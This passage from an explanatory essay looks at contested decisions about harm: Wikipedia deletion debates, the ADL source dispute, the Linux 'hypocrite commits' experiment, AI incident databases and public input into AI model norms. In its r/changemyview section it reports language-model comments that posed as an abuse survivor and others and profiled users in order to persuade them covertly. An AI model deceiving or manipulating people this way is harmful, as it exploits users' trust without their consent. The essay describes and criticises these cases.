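Decisions in X's Community Notes depend on the views of people who rate notes, and Wikipedia's deletion decisions depend on the arguments of editors who join the debate. Many of the people these decisions affect don't take part. Some don't know that anyone is discussing them, some rely on an organisation that editors may not trust, and some find out only afterwards that they were part of an experiment.

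### Women whose articles editors propose to delete

When Donna Strickland shared the Nobel Prize in Physics in October 2018, Wikipedia had no article about her. Articles about her two fellow winners had existed since 2005. Editors had drafted a biography of her, but it never appeared because she had not seemed notable enough. Starting in February 2019, editors deleted and restored the biography of Clarice Phelps, a nuclear scientist who helped discover a chemical element, three times.

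A few well-known cases can't show whether editors treat women differently in general. To find out, Huq and Ciampaglia (2024), in *Survival of the Notable*, traced nearly two million biographies on English Wikipedia from 2001 to November 2023. They recorded when each article began, whether and when an editor nominated it for deletion, and how the debate ended. They then applied survival analysis, a method for estimating how long it takes until something happens, such as the death of a patient. Here the event was a nomination. Their model has the form

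λ(*t*) = λ₀(*t*) × exp(*β*₁*x*₁ + *β*₂*x*₂ + …)

where λ(*t*) is the risk that someone nominates an article at age *t* if nobody has done so before, and λ₀(*t*) is that risk for a baseline article. Each *x* records a feature, such as whether the subject is a woman, and its *β* measures how much that feature matters. For women *β* was 0.23. Since exp(0.23) is about 1.26, a woman's biography ran a 26 per cent higher risk of nomination at any given age than a man's, after the model had allowed for whether the subject was alive and how old Wikipedia was when the article began. Editors seldom nominated people born before 1907, but among those the gap between women and men was wider.

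The raw counts show what happened next.

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Biographies in the data | 390,962 | 1,584,817 |
| Share that editors nominated for deletion | 5.5% | 4.0% |
| Share deleted, among debates with a recorded outcome | 45.9% | 52.4% |
| Share deleted, among all biographies | 2.4% | 2.0% |

Once a deletion debate began, women's biographies were more likely than men's to survive. Huq and Ciampaglia conclude that some editors doubt women's notability too early and that the debate then corrects them. The correction seems incomplete, because women's biographies still disappeared slightly more often overall. Part of that difference is because more of the women were alive, and editors nominate biographies of living people for deletion sooner.

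Instead of keeping or deleting a nominated article, editors sometimes merge it into another or replace it with a redirect, as they did for the two kidnapped boys in 2007. About 20 per cent of women's biographies handled this way ended up in a man's biography, while less than 2 per cent of men's ended up in a woman's. A redirect protected the boys' privacy, but it can also reduce a scientist's biography to a line in her husband's article.

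The study does not establish that editors judged equally good articles differently. The model did not include an article's length, the number of its sources or the subject's occupation, so women's biographies may have attracted more nominations partly because they looked thinner. The data cover only one of several routes to deletion and only the first nomination of each article. They also omit some nominated biographies, and the gender labels come from Wikidata, a separate volunteer database. The study does not examine who made the nominations or why.

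Huq and Ciampaglia summarise earlier studies, which had mixed results. Tripodi examined 22,174 biographies that editors had nominated for deletion between 2017 and 2020, and also found that women's biographies were more likely to be nominated and more likely to be kept. Wagner and colleagues found that women with articles tended to appear in more language editions and more Google results than men did, which suggests that women may have to be more notable to get an article. Lemieux and colleagues found that editors were more likely to delete articles about well-covered female academics as "too soon", but found no such pattern for men. Search results are a poor measure of notability, however, because a thousand results may include no independent source.

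Worku and colleagues, however, found no systematic bias in editors' decisions about articles of particular interest to men or to women. That fits the later study fairly well, since they looked at how debates ended and not at which articles reached one. After the Strickland case, Katherine Maher of the Wikimedia Foundation made a broader defence in the *Los Angeles Times*, arguing that Wikipedia reflects the world's gender bias and does not cause it. Her argument clears the editors of blame, but it doesn't help women whose work newspapers have ignored.

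Bringing more women into the debates might not change much, because the debates already tend to favour women's biographies. This is so even though women made up only 15 to 20 per cent of contributors in 2019, by Maher's figures. The gender gap arises earlier, when a single editor nominates an article for deletion. Huq and Ciampaglia suggest allowing new biographies more time to develop and giving editors a tool to help them check a subject's notability before nominating.

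Giving the subject of an article a veto would work badly. It would not have helped Strickland, who had no article, and a politician could use it to remove a well-sourced scandal. A right of reply is more promising, because a scientist may know of coverage that editors have missed. But it would also have to let subjects argue for deletion, since the high-school pole vaulter of 2007 might have preferred to have no article.

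### The Anti-Defamation League as a source

The Anti-Defamation League, an American organisation, tracks and campaigns against antisemitism. Like the psychologists who objected to the publication of the Rorschach inkblots, it claims to recognise a harm that Wikipedia's editors may miss. Editors responded by asking whether the League is a reliable source.

In 2020, Wikipedia editors rated the Anti-Defamation League a generally reliable source, with a note that some editors distrusted it on Israel. They reopened the question on 6 April 2024. More than 120 volunteers took part over two months, according to the Wikimedia Foundation (2024), and three editors who had not joined the discussion closed it. The three found the League generally unreliable on the Israeli–Palestinian conflict and generally reliable on unrelated subjects. They wrote that it "can roughly be taken as reliable" on antisemitism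 when Israel and Zionism are not involved. Editors may also cite its database of hate symbols, with some care.

Many newspapers reported Wikipedia's decision on the Anti-Defamation League as a ban. The Wikipedian's *Did Wikipedia "ban" the Anti-Defamation League?* pointed out that editors had not put the League in the category of sources they prohibit, which includes the *National Enquirer*. Early reports also described near-agreement that the League could not be trusted on antisemitism, but slightly more than half of the editors surveyed during the debate leaned towards calling it reliable in some form.

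The editors objected mainly that the League treats much criticism of Israel as antisemitism. The League uses the International Holocaust Remembrance Alliance's definition of antisemitism, whose examples include some kinds of criticism of Israel. Statements by the League's chief executive, Jonathan Greenblatt, and a revolt among its staff also counted against it, according to a report by the Jewish Telegraphic Agency, a news service, cited in The Signpost's *In the media* (2024).

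The League's own figures show why the definition matters. In January 2024 it reported more than 3,200 antisemitic incidents in the United States in the three months after the Hamas attack of 7 October. About 1,300 were rallies, including some counted because of anti-Zionist speech. The argument was over whether to call the rallies antisemitic, since nobody doubted that they had taken place.

Greenblatt replied that "we should listen to Jewish people when they tell us what antisemitism is", just as he thought people should listen to Black people about racism. More than 40 Jewish organisations wrote to the Foundation's board in support. In their letter, which MERCAZ USA (2024) published, they accused Wikipedia of "stripping the Jewish community of the right to defend itself". According to The Times of Israel's *Wikipedia rebuffs Jewish groups’ call to override editors’ move against ADL* (2024),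 they also defended the definition, which more than 1,000 governments and institutions have adopted.

The League's second argument relies on Wikipedia's own rules. Johnson, Liou and colleagues (2025) explain in *Recommended Practices for NPOV Research on Wikipedia* that a source with a strong viewpoint is not automatically unreliable. A government's website gives only the official view, but it is a good source for what that view is. By the same reasoning, editors could go on writing that the League considers a rally antisemitic and leave readers to judge.

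The editors have a good argument about the League's totals, because a count of antisemitic incidents depends on a definition as well as on facts, and stating the number as fact adopts that definition. Listening to Jewish people doesn't settle which definition to use, because Jewish scholars and organisations disagree about this one. And if every group could define the harm done to it, Wikipedia would have no way to write about an event in which Israelis and Palestinians both claimed to be the injured party.

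The Foundation refused to overrule the volunteers. One of its vice presidents, Maggie Dennis, told reporters that neither it nor its board makes decisions about content. The Foundation also stressed that the process was open and that the editors who close discussions weigh arguments regardless of participants' backgrounds. But Wikipedia normally bars editors with fewer than 500 edits or less than 30 days' experience from community discussions about the conflict. This rule keeps out throwaway accounts and campaign recruits, but also newcomers who have lost relatives in Israel or Gaza.

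A formal right of reply might have affected the verdict on antisemitism, where editors were fairly evenly split and the League could have explained how it classifies incidents. It probably would not have changed the verdict on the conflict. WhiteHatWiki, a firm that advises clients on Wikipedia, did defend the League in the discussion, without being paid by the League.

### Who edits the articles on the conflict

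In January 2025 the Arbitration Committee closed its fifth large case on the conflict. It banned several prolific editors on both sides from the subject. It also created a sanction that caps an editor's edits about the conflict at a third of their total. As in the Badlydrawnjeff case, the arbitrators judged conduct and left the content of the articles to others.

Two months later, ADL's *Editing for Hate* accused about 30 editors of a years-long campaign to keep criticism of Israel in articles and remove coverage of Palestinian violence. The group had edited about 10,000 articles on the subject, KVIA reported. ADL compared it with other groups of editors, including one that worked on relations between the United States and China. The 30 were more than twice as active as others and communicated with one another 18 times as much, according to JNS's *ADL report finds clear evidence of anti-Israel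 bias among Wikipedia editors*.

Those numbers are consistent with a coordinated campaign, but people who have argued over the same articles for years will also talk to one another a great deal. The League's examples are stronger evidence of slant. It cited an editor who had removed a reference to sexual violence during the 7 October attacks from the main article on Hamas. The Pittsburgh Jewish Chronicle's *Et tu, Wikipedia?* noted that the Foundation had told JNS it "categorically" condemned antisemitism.

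The follow-up, ADL's *Damage Done* (2026), appeared in October 2026. By the League's count, Wikipedia had since banned six editors from the subject and three from the whole site, and the coordinated activity had fallen by about 95 per cent. Israel National News' *ADL* (2026) lists its complaints about what remained:

- On six prominent articles, 91 per cent of one banned editor's work was still in the text.
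- Nobody had systematically reviewed the banned editors' contributions.
- Eleven newly identified accounts and eight from the original group were still editing, by quieter methods such as undoing other people's changes.
- Three days after the 7 October attacks, an editor had moved most of the material on Hamas's antisemitism and human rights abuses out of the main article, which was getting nearly a million views a day, into a less-read one.

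The League's strongest point is that when arbitrators ban someone for manipulating articles, that person's changes stay until other editors agree to alter them, and agreement is hard to get on a subject this divisive. Greenblatt wants the Foundation to audit the banned editors' work.

Defenders of the arbitrators can reply that a person banned for bad conduct may still have written accurate sentences, and that the 91 per cent would suggest neglect only if it were much higher than the usual survival rate on those pages. Editors also routinely split long articles, although the timing of the Hamas change gives critics reason for suspicion. An audit by the Foundation would put its staff in charge of content, the power editors most want to deny them. An audit by volunteers from outside the subject would raise fewer objections, if enough could be found.

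Opponents of the League see its reports as pressure. Tech for Palestine's *Israel Is Attacking Wikipedia* (November 2026) accused it of helping to expose and intimidate editors and of using politicians to influence the Foundation. Tech for Palestine is not a neutral observer either, since critics had accused its members of organising edits through a chat server. But the fear of exposure is a serious objection, because if editors give up a subject when strangers may publish their names, fewer people are left to judge it.

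Editors have refused special authority to Wikipedia's supporters as well as its critics. In November 2025 Jimmy Wales objected to the article "Gaza genocide", which stated in Wikipedia's own voice that Israel was committing genocide. He proposed saying that governments and legal bodies had "described or rejected" the term. *A Wikipedia Of Alternative Facts?* (Wilmot, 2026) reports that one editor told him to "show your homework". A veto for the League would therefore have given an outside organisation more power than Wikipedia's co-founder has. Other groups claiming to speak for victims would have asked for a veto too, and the articles on the conflict would have lost most of their sources.

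### Flawed patches for the Linux kernel

In the Linux case, nobody asked the people concerned. In August 2020 Qiushi Wu, a doctoral student at the University of Minnesota, and his supervisor, Kangjie Lu, sent a handful of patches to Linux kernel developers under invented names. The patches looked like minor repairs, but most would have introduced a new flaw. Wu and Lu called them "hypocrite commits" and wanted to know whether reviewers would notice the flaws. They planned to warn any maintainer who approved one and supply a correct version, so that no flaw would enter the kernel.

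Wu and Lu did not consult the university's review board before the study. After critics objected that autumn, the board decided that the study was not research on human beings. American rules define research on human beings by whether investigators obtain information about living individuals, and Wu and Lu said they had studied the process of accepting patches and collected no personal data. Under this interpretation, the board had no reason to ask how much risk the patch reviewers had faced.

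Kernel developers thought the reviewers were plainly the subjects of the experiment. The deception had taken up their time and damaged their trust, and a mistake could have put everyone who runs Linux at risk. In April 2021 another student in Lu's group submitted patches that maintainers considered useless, and Greg Kroah-Hartman suspected a second experiment. "Our community does not appreciate being experimented on," he wrote. He banned contributions from the whole university and began removing its earlier ones. The student said the patches came from a new tool for finding bugs.

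The researchers' best argument is that real attackers do the same thing without a warning at the end. In 2024 a contributor to XZ, a widely used compression library, turned out to have hidden a backdoor in it after spending about two years winning the maintainer's trust. Wu and Lu said they could not ask permission because reviewers would then have been looking for bad patches.

That explains why Wu and Lu could not tell the reviewers, but they could still have asked Linus Torvalds or the Technical Advisory Board for approval. When companies hire people to attack their own systems, a few managers approve the test and the other staff are not told. If the board had held a veto, it would have either stopped the experiment or made it legitimate by approving it, and its approval would not have made the results any worse.

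The developers could object only after the experiment had taken up their time, but their objections had a large effect. The university's computer science department suspended the research, and the Linux Foundation, which supports kernel development, asked the researchers to withdraw their paper. The researchers apologised and withdrew it from the conference that had accepted it. Developers then rechecked 435 contributions from the university and found that most were sound but 39 needed fixing. The Technical Advisory Board concluded that reviewers had caught or ignored every flawed patch in the experiment.

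Under the comparative account of harm, the patches themselves did not harm Linux users. The developers lost some hours in 2020 and many more in 2021, because they could no longer assume that the university's contributions were honest. A board that looks only for personal data will miss this lost time.

### Undisclosed AI comments on r/changemyview

On r/changemyview, a subreddit with about 3.8 million members, people post an opinion and invite others to change their mind. Anyone who succeeds gets a mark called a delta. The rules require people to disclose AI-written comments. From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich posted more than 1,700 comments written by language models from a set of accounts, without disclosing that AI had written them. Some accounts posed as particular people, including a rape victim, a counsellor for abuse survivors and a Black man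 opposed to Black Lives Matter. For some comments, a model first guessed the other person's age, sex, ethnicity, location and politics from their posting history.

The researchers' draft paper reported that the comments changed minds three to six times as often as human members' comments did. The researchers told the moderators about the experiment only in March 2025, and the moderators told the members in April.

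Unlike the Minnesota board, the ethics committee in Zurich considered the project in advance. It called the study "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as far as possible and follow the platform's rules. The advice was not binding, and the researchers broke the subreddit's rule. The moderators also complained that the researchers had moved from general arguments to personalised ones without consulting the committee again.

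When the moderators objected, the university formally warned the lead researcher. But it judged that the risks, such as trauma, were minimal, and that blocking publication would be out of proportion to the value of the findings. The university was estimating how likely a comment was to injure someone, while the moderators were objecting to the manipulation itself. A member who confided in a supposed abuse survivor had a stake in that person being real, whether or not the lie caused distress. On Feinberg's definition, deceiving that member can be harm even if trauma is rare.

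The researchers answered that a person had checked each comment before posting it, and that people who knew about the test would not have behaved naturally. They thought the public needed to know how persuasive such systems are before someone used them in secret for worse purposes. This is a strong argument for studying AI persuasion, but it is weaker as a defence of running the test on the subreddit because, as the moderators pointed out, OpenAI had measured persuasion with old posts from the same subreddit, without showing AI comments to unsuspecting members.

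The university's position did not last. Reddit banned the accounts, and its chief lawyer announced formal legal demands. The researchers then decided not to publish. The university promised stricter reviews, including coordinating with online communities before researchers experiment on them.

A moderator on the ethics committee would probably have changed the outcome earlier by explaining that the rule against undisclosed AI was central to the forum. A moderators' veto would almost certainly have stopped the study, but it would also have let a few volunteers decide for millions of members, some of whom might have been happy to help. The researchers could have asked those members to sign up for a study in which some replies, at unannounced times, would come from a machine. Psychologists often get consent to deception this way. The university's new commitment to coordinate with communities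 is weaker than a veto, because a committee can consult a community that objects and still approve the experiment.

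## How do public databases decide what counts as harm caused by AI?

The University of Zurich and the moderators of r/changemyview disagreed about how much harm the undisclosed AI comments had done. Editors at two public databases have to make that kind of judgement whenever someone sends them a news story about AI. The databases are the AI Incident Database, which opened to the public in November 2020, and the AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies) repository. Researchers and policymakers use the entries as evidence of what goes wrong with AI, so what the editors count as an incident affects how much harm AI appears to cause.

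### Who submits and who edits

Anyone can submit a case to either database for editors to review, according to *From Incidents to Insights* (2025), and most of the material comes from news and trade media. At the AI Incident Database, a "report" is a source, such as an article or a court document. An "incident" is the editors' summary of the event behind it. As Atherton and McGregor (2026) explain in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, an incident has to pass five tests:

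1. There was a specific event or a traceable series of events.
2. The source identifies an AI system, even if nobody knows the exact model.
3. The system helped to cause the harm.
4. Someone or something suffered harm, or nearly did, and it went beyond ordinary inconvenience.
5. At least one source supports the essential facts.

The editors don't investigate events themselves. Like Wikipedia's editors they rely on published sources, so harm that nobody has written about stays out.

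*Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) thanks 96 named submitters, but Daniel Atherton, the database's lead editor, has probably created more than half of its entries. The site credits him with 902 new incidents, and incident numbers have reached 1,697. Anonymous submitters have contributed 156 between them, and Khoa Lam, a former data editor, has contributed 93. The site lists only one other incident editor, Sean McGregor, who started the database. Engineers at the Digital Safety Research Institute, part of the nonprofit UL Research Institutes, work on its software. The database depends much more on Atherton than on most of its volunteers.

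Two editors can apply a rule more consistently than a crowd can. But if the editors' idea of harm is too narrow, no wider community votes or closes a discussion to correct it. In their guide, Atherton and McGregor acknowledge part of this danger by warning editors not to apply one country's assumptions about privacy or dignity everywhere.

AIAAIC relied more heavily on volunteers when it rewrote its list of harms. In *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms*, Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues (2024) describe a group of more than 25 people who met at least every two weeks from June 2023. The group decided by rough consensus, a method from internet engineering that requires members to address objections but not to satisfy every objector. It settled on nine types of harm, including physical, psychological, political and environmental harm, and divided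 them into 69 narrower kinds.

To test the definitions, the volunteers labelled 39 incidents separately and compared the results, using a measure of agreement called Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

An agreement score of 1 means that everyone chose the same labels, and 0 means that they agreed no more often than chance. When people chose different labels, the group revised its definitions. This is a sensible way to find words that people understand differently, but the people who agreed had written the definitions together and had not yet tested the list on outsiders. They also doubted that they could keep putting in so many hours.

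### Two definitions of an incident and a third for governments

The AI Incident Database defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system is implicated. If a danger has not yet hurt anyone, the editors call it an "issue".

AIAAIC defines an incident as "a sudden known or unknown event" that becomes public as a disruption, loss, emergency or crisis (quoted in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, 2025). "Sudden" fits a car crash better than years of unfair decisions, and an event must become public to count. The repository is broader than this definition suggests, and also covers job losses, environmental damage and misleading marketing, according to *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025), which counted 1,009 incidents and 411 issues in September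 2024.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, wanted terms that different countries could share. Paeth and McGregor were among the experts who helped draft them, UL Research Institutes' *Digital Safety Research Institute Helps Define AI Safety Terminology* reports. OECD's *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (2024) separates incidents, where harm has happened, from hazards, where it might. In the wording that the research blog beSpacific reproduces, an incident "directly or indirectly leads to" at least one of these:

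- injury to people's health
- disruption of critical infrastructure
- a violation of human rights, or of laws protecting fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

The OECD's definition doesn't include the word "alleged", so strictly, someone has to establish the harm before an event counts. News reports can seldom do that, and the OECD's own AI Incidents Monitor relies on public reports much like those the databases use. The table applies the two schemes to four cases.

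| Case | AI Incident Database | OECD definitions |
|---|---|---|
| A driverless car injures a pedestrian | Incident | Incident |
| A bank clerk stops a customer from sending money to a scammer who cloned a relative's voice | Incident, as a near harm | Hazard |
| Researchers show that a model is open to an attack nobody has yet tried | Issue | Hazard |
| Soldiers use facial recognition on a population, with no known mistake | Issue | Incident if it violates human rights, otherwise hazard |

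*Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) describes at least nine reports about Israeli forces using facial recognition at Palestinian checkpoints. Editors of the AI Incident Database held the reports back until someone documented a misidentification. On another view, the system harms Palestinians' rights to privacy and non-discrimination even if it never makes a mistake. McGregor and colleagues saw a difficulty with this view, because Palestinians might say that the guards would harm them even without the cameras, in which case the AI would not be the cause.

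That reply is weaker for privacy than for the other harms of a checkpoint, since a guard can't recognise and record everyone who passes. The editors created the "issue" category partly to keep such reports without calling them incidents. This compromise was useful, but it left the checkpoints out of the incident total. In 2024 Paeth and colleagues planned to bring "issues" into line with the OECD's "hazards", but the October 2026 guide still uses "issue".

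### Near misses and allegations

The AI Incident Database lists Uber's self-driving cars running red lights as Incident 8 because they could easily have hit someone. An event counts as a near harm only if something outside the system prevented the injury. Atherton and McGregor give the example of a robot that moves dangerously until a worker cuts the power. If the robot detects the problem and shuts itself down, the event usually isn't a near harm, because a safeguard worked. Without this rule, every blocked attack would be an incident. But both robots may have the same fault, and an engineer trying to prevent the next accident would want to know about both.

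Editors handle allegations mainly through wording. A title has to include a word such as "reportedly" or "allegedly" when the facts are in dispute, and an allegation is still treated as unproven if the company settles. If later evidence undermines the claim that AI was involved, the editors may reclassify the entry or remove it. When McGregor founded the database, he avoided the problem of wording titles by leaving incidents untitled. *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (2020) explains that companies and nonprofits would have found it hard to agree on titles.

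The AI Incident Database tends to include unproven accusations with a warning, whereas Wikipedia's rules for private people accused of crimes favour leaving them out. Including them makes sense when the accused is a company, because companies have little reason to report their own failures and waiting for proof would leave out many real cases. However, the database's total then includes some incidents that may never have happened.

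Some harms are hard to confirm even when the facts are clear. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, separates tangible harm, meaning observable injury, loss or damage, from intangible harm, such as a violation of rights. Two annotators classify each incident independently, and reviewers then check the result. Paeth and colleagues report that better definitions and examples reduced disagreement between annotators but did not end it, partly because people have different cultures and experiences.

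### Harm to many people

From about 2013, Dutch authorities wrongly accused thousands of families of childcare benefit fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Many children went into foster care, and the government resigned. The harm is not in dispute, but Paeth and colleagues could not say exactly when the algorithm began contributing to it, when the harm ended, or whether to record one incident or one for every family. The database has a single entry for the whole case.

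The editors found it even harder to classify harm that no individual might notice. Incident 348 concerns a finding that YouTube recommended videos about election fraud more often to people who already doubted the result. It is unclear whether this harmed any particular viewer, but the editors included it because the recommendations could harm society by polarising political debate. Under the current, stricter guide, studies that report a pattern without identifiable events are issues, so editors might not count a similar finding as an incident today.

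Under Feinberg's definition, a small setback to each of a million people is still harm, but a rule that counts only events will miss it. MIT's *Harm Taxonomy*, which uses a language model to rate the severity of entries in the AI Incident Database, leaves out harms that build up over many events, such as the loss of jobs. AIAAIC has categories for some of these harms, including damage to public health and loss of livelihood.

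One fault can harm many people separately. For example, a chatbot that invents facts can mislead thousands of users in the same way, and two editors can't write an entry for each case. McGregor and colleagues proposed calling these repeats "variants", meaning further incidents with the same system, similar causes and similar harm. A second newspaper article or a later lawsuit about the same event only adds a report to the existing entry. However, editors may record both a disinformation campaign and one notable video from it, so the same conduct can appear twice.

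### Whether the AI caused it

Atherton and McGregor ask whether the harm would probably have happened "in substantially the same way" without the AI system. This test is close to the comparative account of harm, but its wording lets editors count some harms that would have happened anyway by other means. Suppose a scammer clones a daughter's voice to defraud her father, and would otherwise have defrauded him by letter. The comparative account would find no harm in the call, but the editors can still count it because a letter is a different way of defrauding him. However, they then have to decide which differences are substantial.

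The test excludes events where AI is only in the background. If a company's AI project leaks employees' data through ordinary password or permission mistakes, the leak is outside the database's scope. Cases where AI played a part in only some of the harm are harder to judge. Incident 1697 concerns a former police officer in California who reportedly used a licence-plate reader system to track a woman he was seeing and her romantic partners. He also contacted her thousands of times by phone and message, which needed no AI, so the system is implicated in the tracking but not in everything he did to her.

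Paeth and colleagues accept that some causal questions have no available answer, because they depend on what would have happened otherwise and the technical records may be missing. One of the schemes that researchers apply to the database therefore labels each technical cause "known" or "potential". This is more honest than forcing a yes or no, but anyone who only counts entries will not see the label.

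### One court filing under two schemes

In 2026 the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell filed an emergency motion containing AI-generated legal errors in a New York bankruptcy case, *In re Prince Global Holdings*. Atherton and McGregor use it as a model entry because it was a specific event, the errors came from an AI system, and the filing burdened the court and the other parties. Under their rules, the motion counts as one incident however many newspapers covered it, and a filing can still qualify after it is corrected. The errors would not have counted as an incident if a colleague had caught them in a draft.

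The motion is probably not an incident under the OECD's definition. It injured nobody and disrupted no critical infrastructure. If the firm corrected the motion before the judge relied on it, it would be hard to show that anyone lost a legal right, so the motion would be a hazard. Someone could still argue that the other side's extra legal fees were harm to property, or that false citations undermined the right to a fair hearing. The OECD lets each country decide which incidents and hazards to deal with, so two governments could classify the motion differently.

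Counting harms instead of incidents also changes the total. Abercrombie and colleagues let annotators record every harm they find in a case and mark each as actual or potential. An annotator could list the extra fees as an actual financial loss and the threat to a fair hearing as a potential loss of due process. The motion would then add one to the AI Incident Database's total, probably nothing to a strict count of OECD incidents, and two to a count of harms under AIAAIC's list.

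### What the totals can support

The entries are good evidence that a kind of harm has happened and of how it came about. A law firm deciding whether to check AI-written citations can learn a lot from the Prince motion, even if such errors are rare. The totals are much weaker evidence of how common the harm is. They include near misses and unproved claims, so they are not even a minimum, and one entry may represent thousands of victims.

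Figures from different sources also measure different things. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) analyses 1,901 incidents. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026) lists 289 cyberattacks since 2023 in which attackers used AI or may have done so, grades the evidence for each, and rates 146 as confirmed. *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands* (Marcus, September 2026) relays an Axios report of at least that many incidents involving AI agents, most of them not known to have caused real-world harm. Many of these cases would probably fail the public databases' tests, so the figure does not show that the databases missed tens of thousands of harms.

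The share of each type of incident in a database is not a reliable measure of how common that type of harm is. In *RiskNet* (2026), a collection that software classified from news stories, about 20 per cent of incidents involved AI that lacked capability or robustness, and 18 per cent involved cyberattacks, weapons or mass harm. These figures cover only what journalists reported. Atherton and McGregor expect wealthy countries, famous companies and English-language reports to be overrepresented, and harm inside private organisations to be underrepresented. A company with many products will also have more entries than a careless one with few users.

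The number of AI-assisted cyberattacks on the hacking list rose from 80 in 2025 to 177 by mid-November 2026. The increase is large enough that attackers are probably using AI more, but part of it may be because security firms and journalists have had more reason to look for AI use.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) found that AI use was growing much faster than incidents, even when the researchers varied their assumptions. But their index mixes actual harms with lawsuits and with misuse that companies had blocked. Part of it also comes from the AI Incident Database, where the number of new entries depends on how many one editor, Atherton, can write. The finding is therefore consistent with AI becoming safer per use, but also with editors falling further behind.

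A researcher from Carnegie Mellon University (2026) argued at a US government workshop that a mandatory, federally overseen repository would bring in validated first-hand reports. That would reduce dependence on journalists and a few editors. Paeth and colleagues expect gaps even then, because companies may not have kept records of what happened.

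## What happens when the public is asked to set norms for AI behaviour?

The editors of the AI Incident Database classify harm after somebody has reported it. Companies that build AI models have to decide what counts as harm before then, because training determines which requests a model refuses and what it will say about people. Anthropic and OpenAI write the norms for their models themselves, but each has also tried a pluralistic process, a procedure for setting shared rules among people with different values.

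### A constitution from a thousand Americans

Anthropic trains its Claude models partly with a method called Constitutional AI, which it introduced in 2022. The company writes a list of principles, known as a constitution, and during training a model drafts answers and revises them to fit the principles better. A model then compares pairs of answers and picks the one that better fits a given principle, and further training makes Claude more likely to give answers like the ones picked. A principle to choose the less harmful answer can affect many thousands of these comparisons, so whoever writes the list has considerable influence over what counts as harmful.

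Anthropic's staff wrote the first list of norms, borrowing from sources such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. In 2023 the company and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, tested a list that came from the public. Saffron Huang, Divya Siddarth and colleagues described the experiment in *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024).

About 1,000 American adults took part, in a sample meant to resemble the population in age, gender, income and region. They used Polis, a website where people submit short statements and vote on other people's. Taiwan's government had used it to help write rules for Uber, as Kuo, Chen and colleagues (2025) note in *PolicyCraft*. The participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, about 34 each. Polis has no reply button, so they could not debate each other's statements as Wikipedia editors do.

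The researchers first removed statements that were hateful, off-topic, repetitive or impossible to carry out. Polis then sorted the participants into two groups according to how they had voted, much as Community Notes infers raters' viewpoints from their ratings. To find statements that both groups supported, Polis estimates the chance that a member of each group agrees and multiplies the estimates together:

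score = (A₁ + 1)/(N₁ + 2) × (A₂ + 1)/(N₂ + 2)

N is the number of people in a group who voted on the statement, and A is the number who agreed. The extra 1 and 2 keep the estimate away from 0 and 1 when few people have voted, so a single vote in favour gives an estimate of two thirds. The table shows two invented statements.

| | Group 1 (98 votes) | Group 2 (48 votes) | Agreement overall | Score |
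|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement A | 97 agree, so 0.98 | 9 agree, so 0.20 | 73% | 0.20 |
| Statement B | 69 agree, so 0.70 | 34 agree, so 0.70 | 71% | 0.49 |

A simple majority vote would rank statement A slightly higher, but statement B has a much higher score. The researchers kept statements with high scores, combined similar ones and rewrote them as instructions for choosing between two answers.

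Some statements failed because few people liked them, including one that AI should be an ordained minister. Others divided the two groups, including one that put the common good ahead of individual rights and another that put individual liberty ahead of collective welfare. The public list left out both, so it gave the model no guidance on a question that many arguments about harm depend on. A Wikipedia editor closing a divided debate faces the same lack of agreement but still has to decide whether the article stays.

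About half the ideas in the public's list of norms also appeared in Anthropic's. The public put more emphasis on impartiality and on accessibility for people with disabilities, and tended to describe behaviour to encourage more than behaviour to avoid.

The researchers trained one model on each list and compared them. The two did equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and people who talked to them found them about equally helpful and harmless. The model trained on the public's list showed less bias in nine areas, including age, religion and disability. The bias test asks questions about people that the text doesn't answer, and checks whether the model falls back on a stereotype. On contentious subjects, the public's model also tended to recast the question positively where the other refused. This is good evidence that public input need not make a model worse, but weaker evidence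 that the public's ideas made it better, because the researchers chose the cut-off, merged the statements and rewrote them.

The model was an experiment, but when Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024, it added a principle about respecting disability rights, which it credited to this work.

### OpenAI asks about its Model Spec

OpenAI's closest equivalent to a constitution is the Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave, first published in 2024. It has two main kinds of rule. Hard rules apply whatever a user or developer wants, and mostly forbid help with catastrophic risks, direct physical harm or lawbreaking. People can change defaults, such as a model's usual tone.

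OpenAI mentioned pilot studies with around 1,000 people in *Sharing the latest Model Spec*. Its larger report on public input, *Collective alignment*, came out in August 2025. The roughly 1,000 participants in that report lived in 19 countries, about a third of them in the United States. All could read English, but they could explain their views in their own languages.

Each participant saw between 5 and 20 prompts on subjects where people might reasonably want different answers. Every prompt came with four possible responses, one from GPT-4o and three that the researchers had generated to cover a range of opinions. Participants ranked the four responses and explained their choices. They also scored the responses against ready-made criteria and wrote criteria of their own. OpenAI did not ask them to read the Spec.

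To compare these rankings with the Spec, the researchers had another model, GPT-5 Thinking, read the Spec and rank the same responses. Participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80 per cent of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Most disagreements were over political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

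The 80 per cent figure depends on the model that did the ranking. OpenAI acknowledged that this model had learned from data about human preferences, which probably influenced how it interpreted the Spec. If the Spec's wording was ambiguous and the model chose the reading people tend to like, the figure would overstate how well the text itself matches people's preferences. The figure also can't show whether participants would have accepted the rules themselves.

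The researchers then turned the disagreements into proposed amendments in two ways. In one, a model looked for patterns in the disagreements, drafted changes and kept those that brought its rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and a model checked whether participants' written reasons supported them. The researcher noticed that people would want a model to respond to indirect signs of suicidal intent, a preference the automated method missed. But a researcher couldn't read every response from a much larger group.

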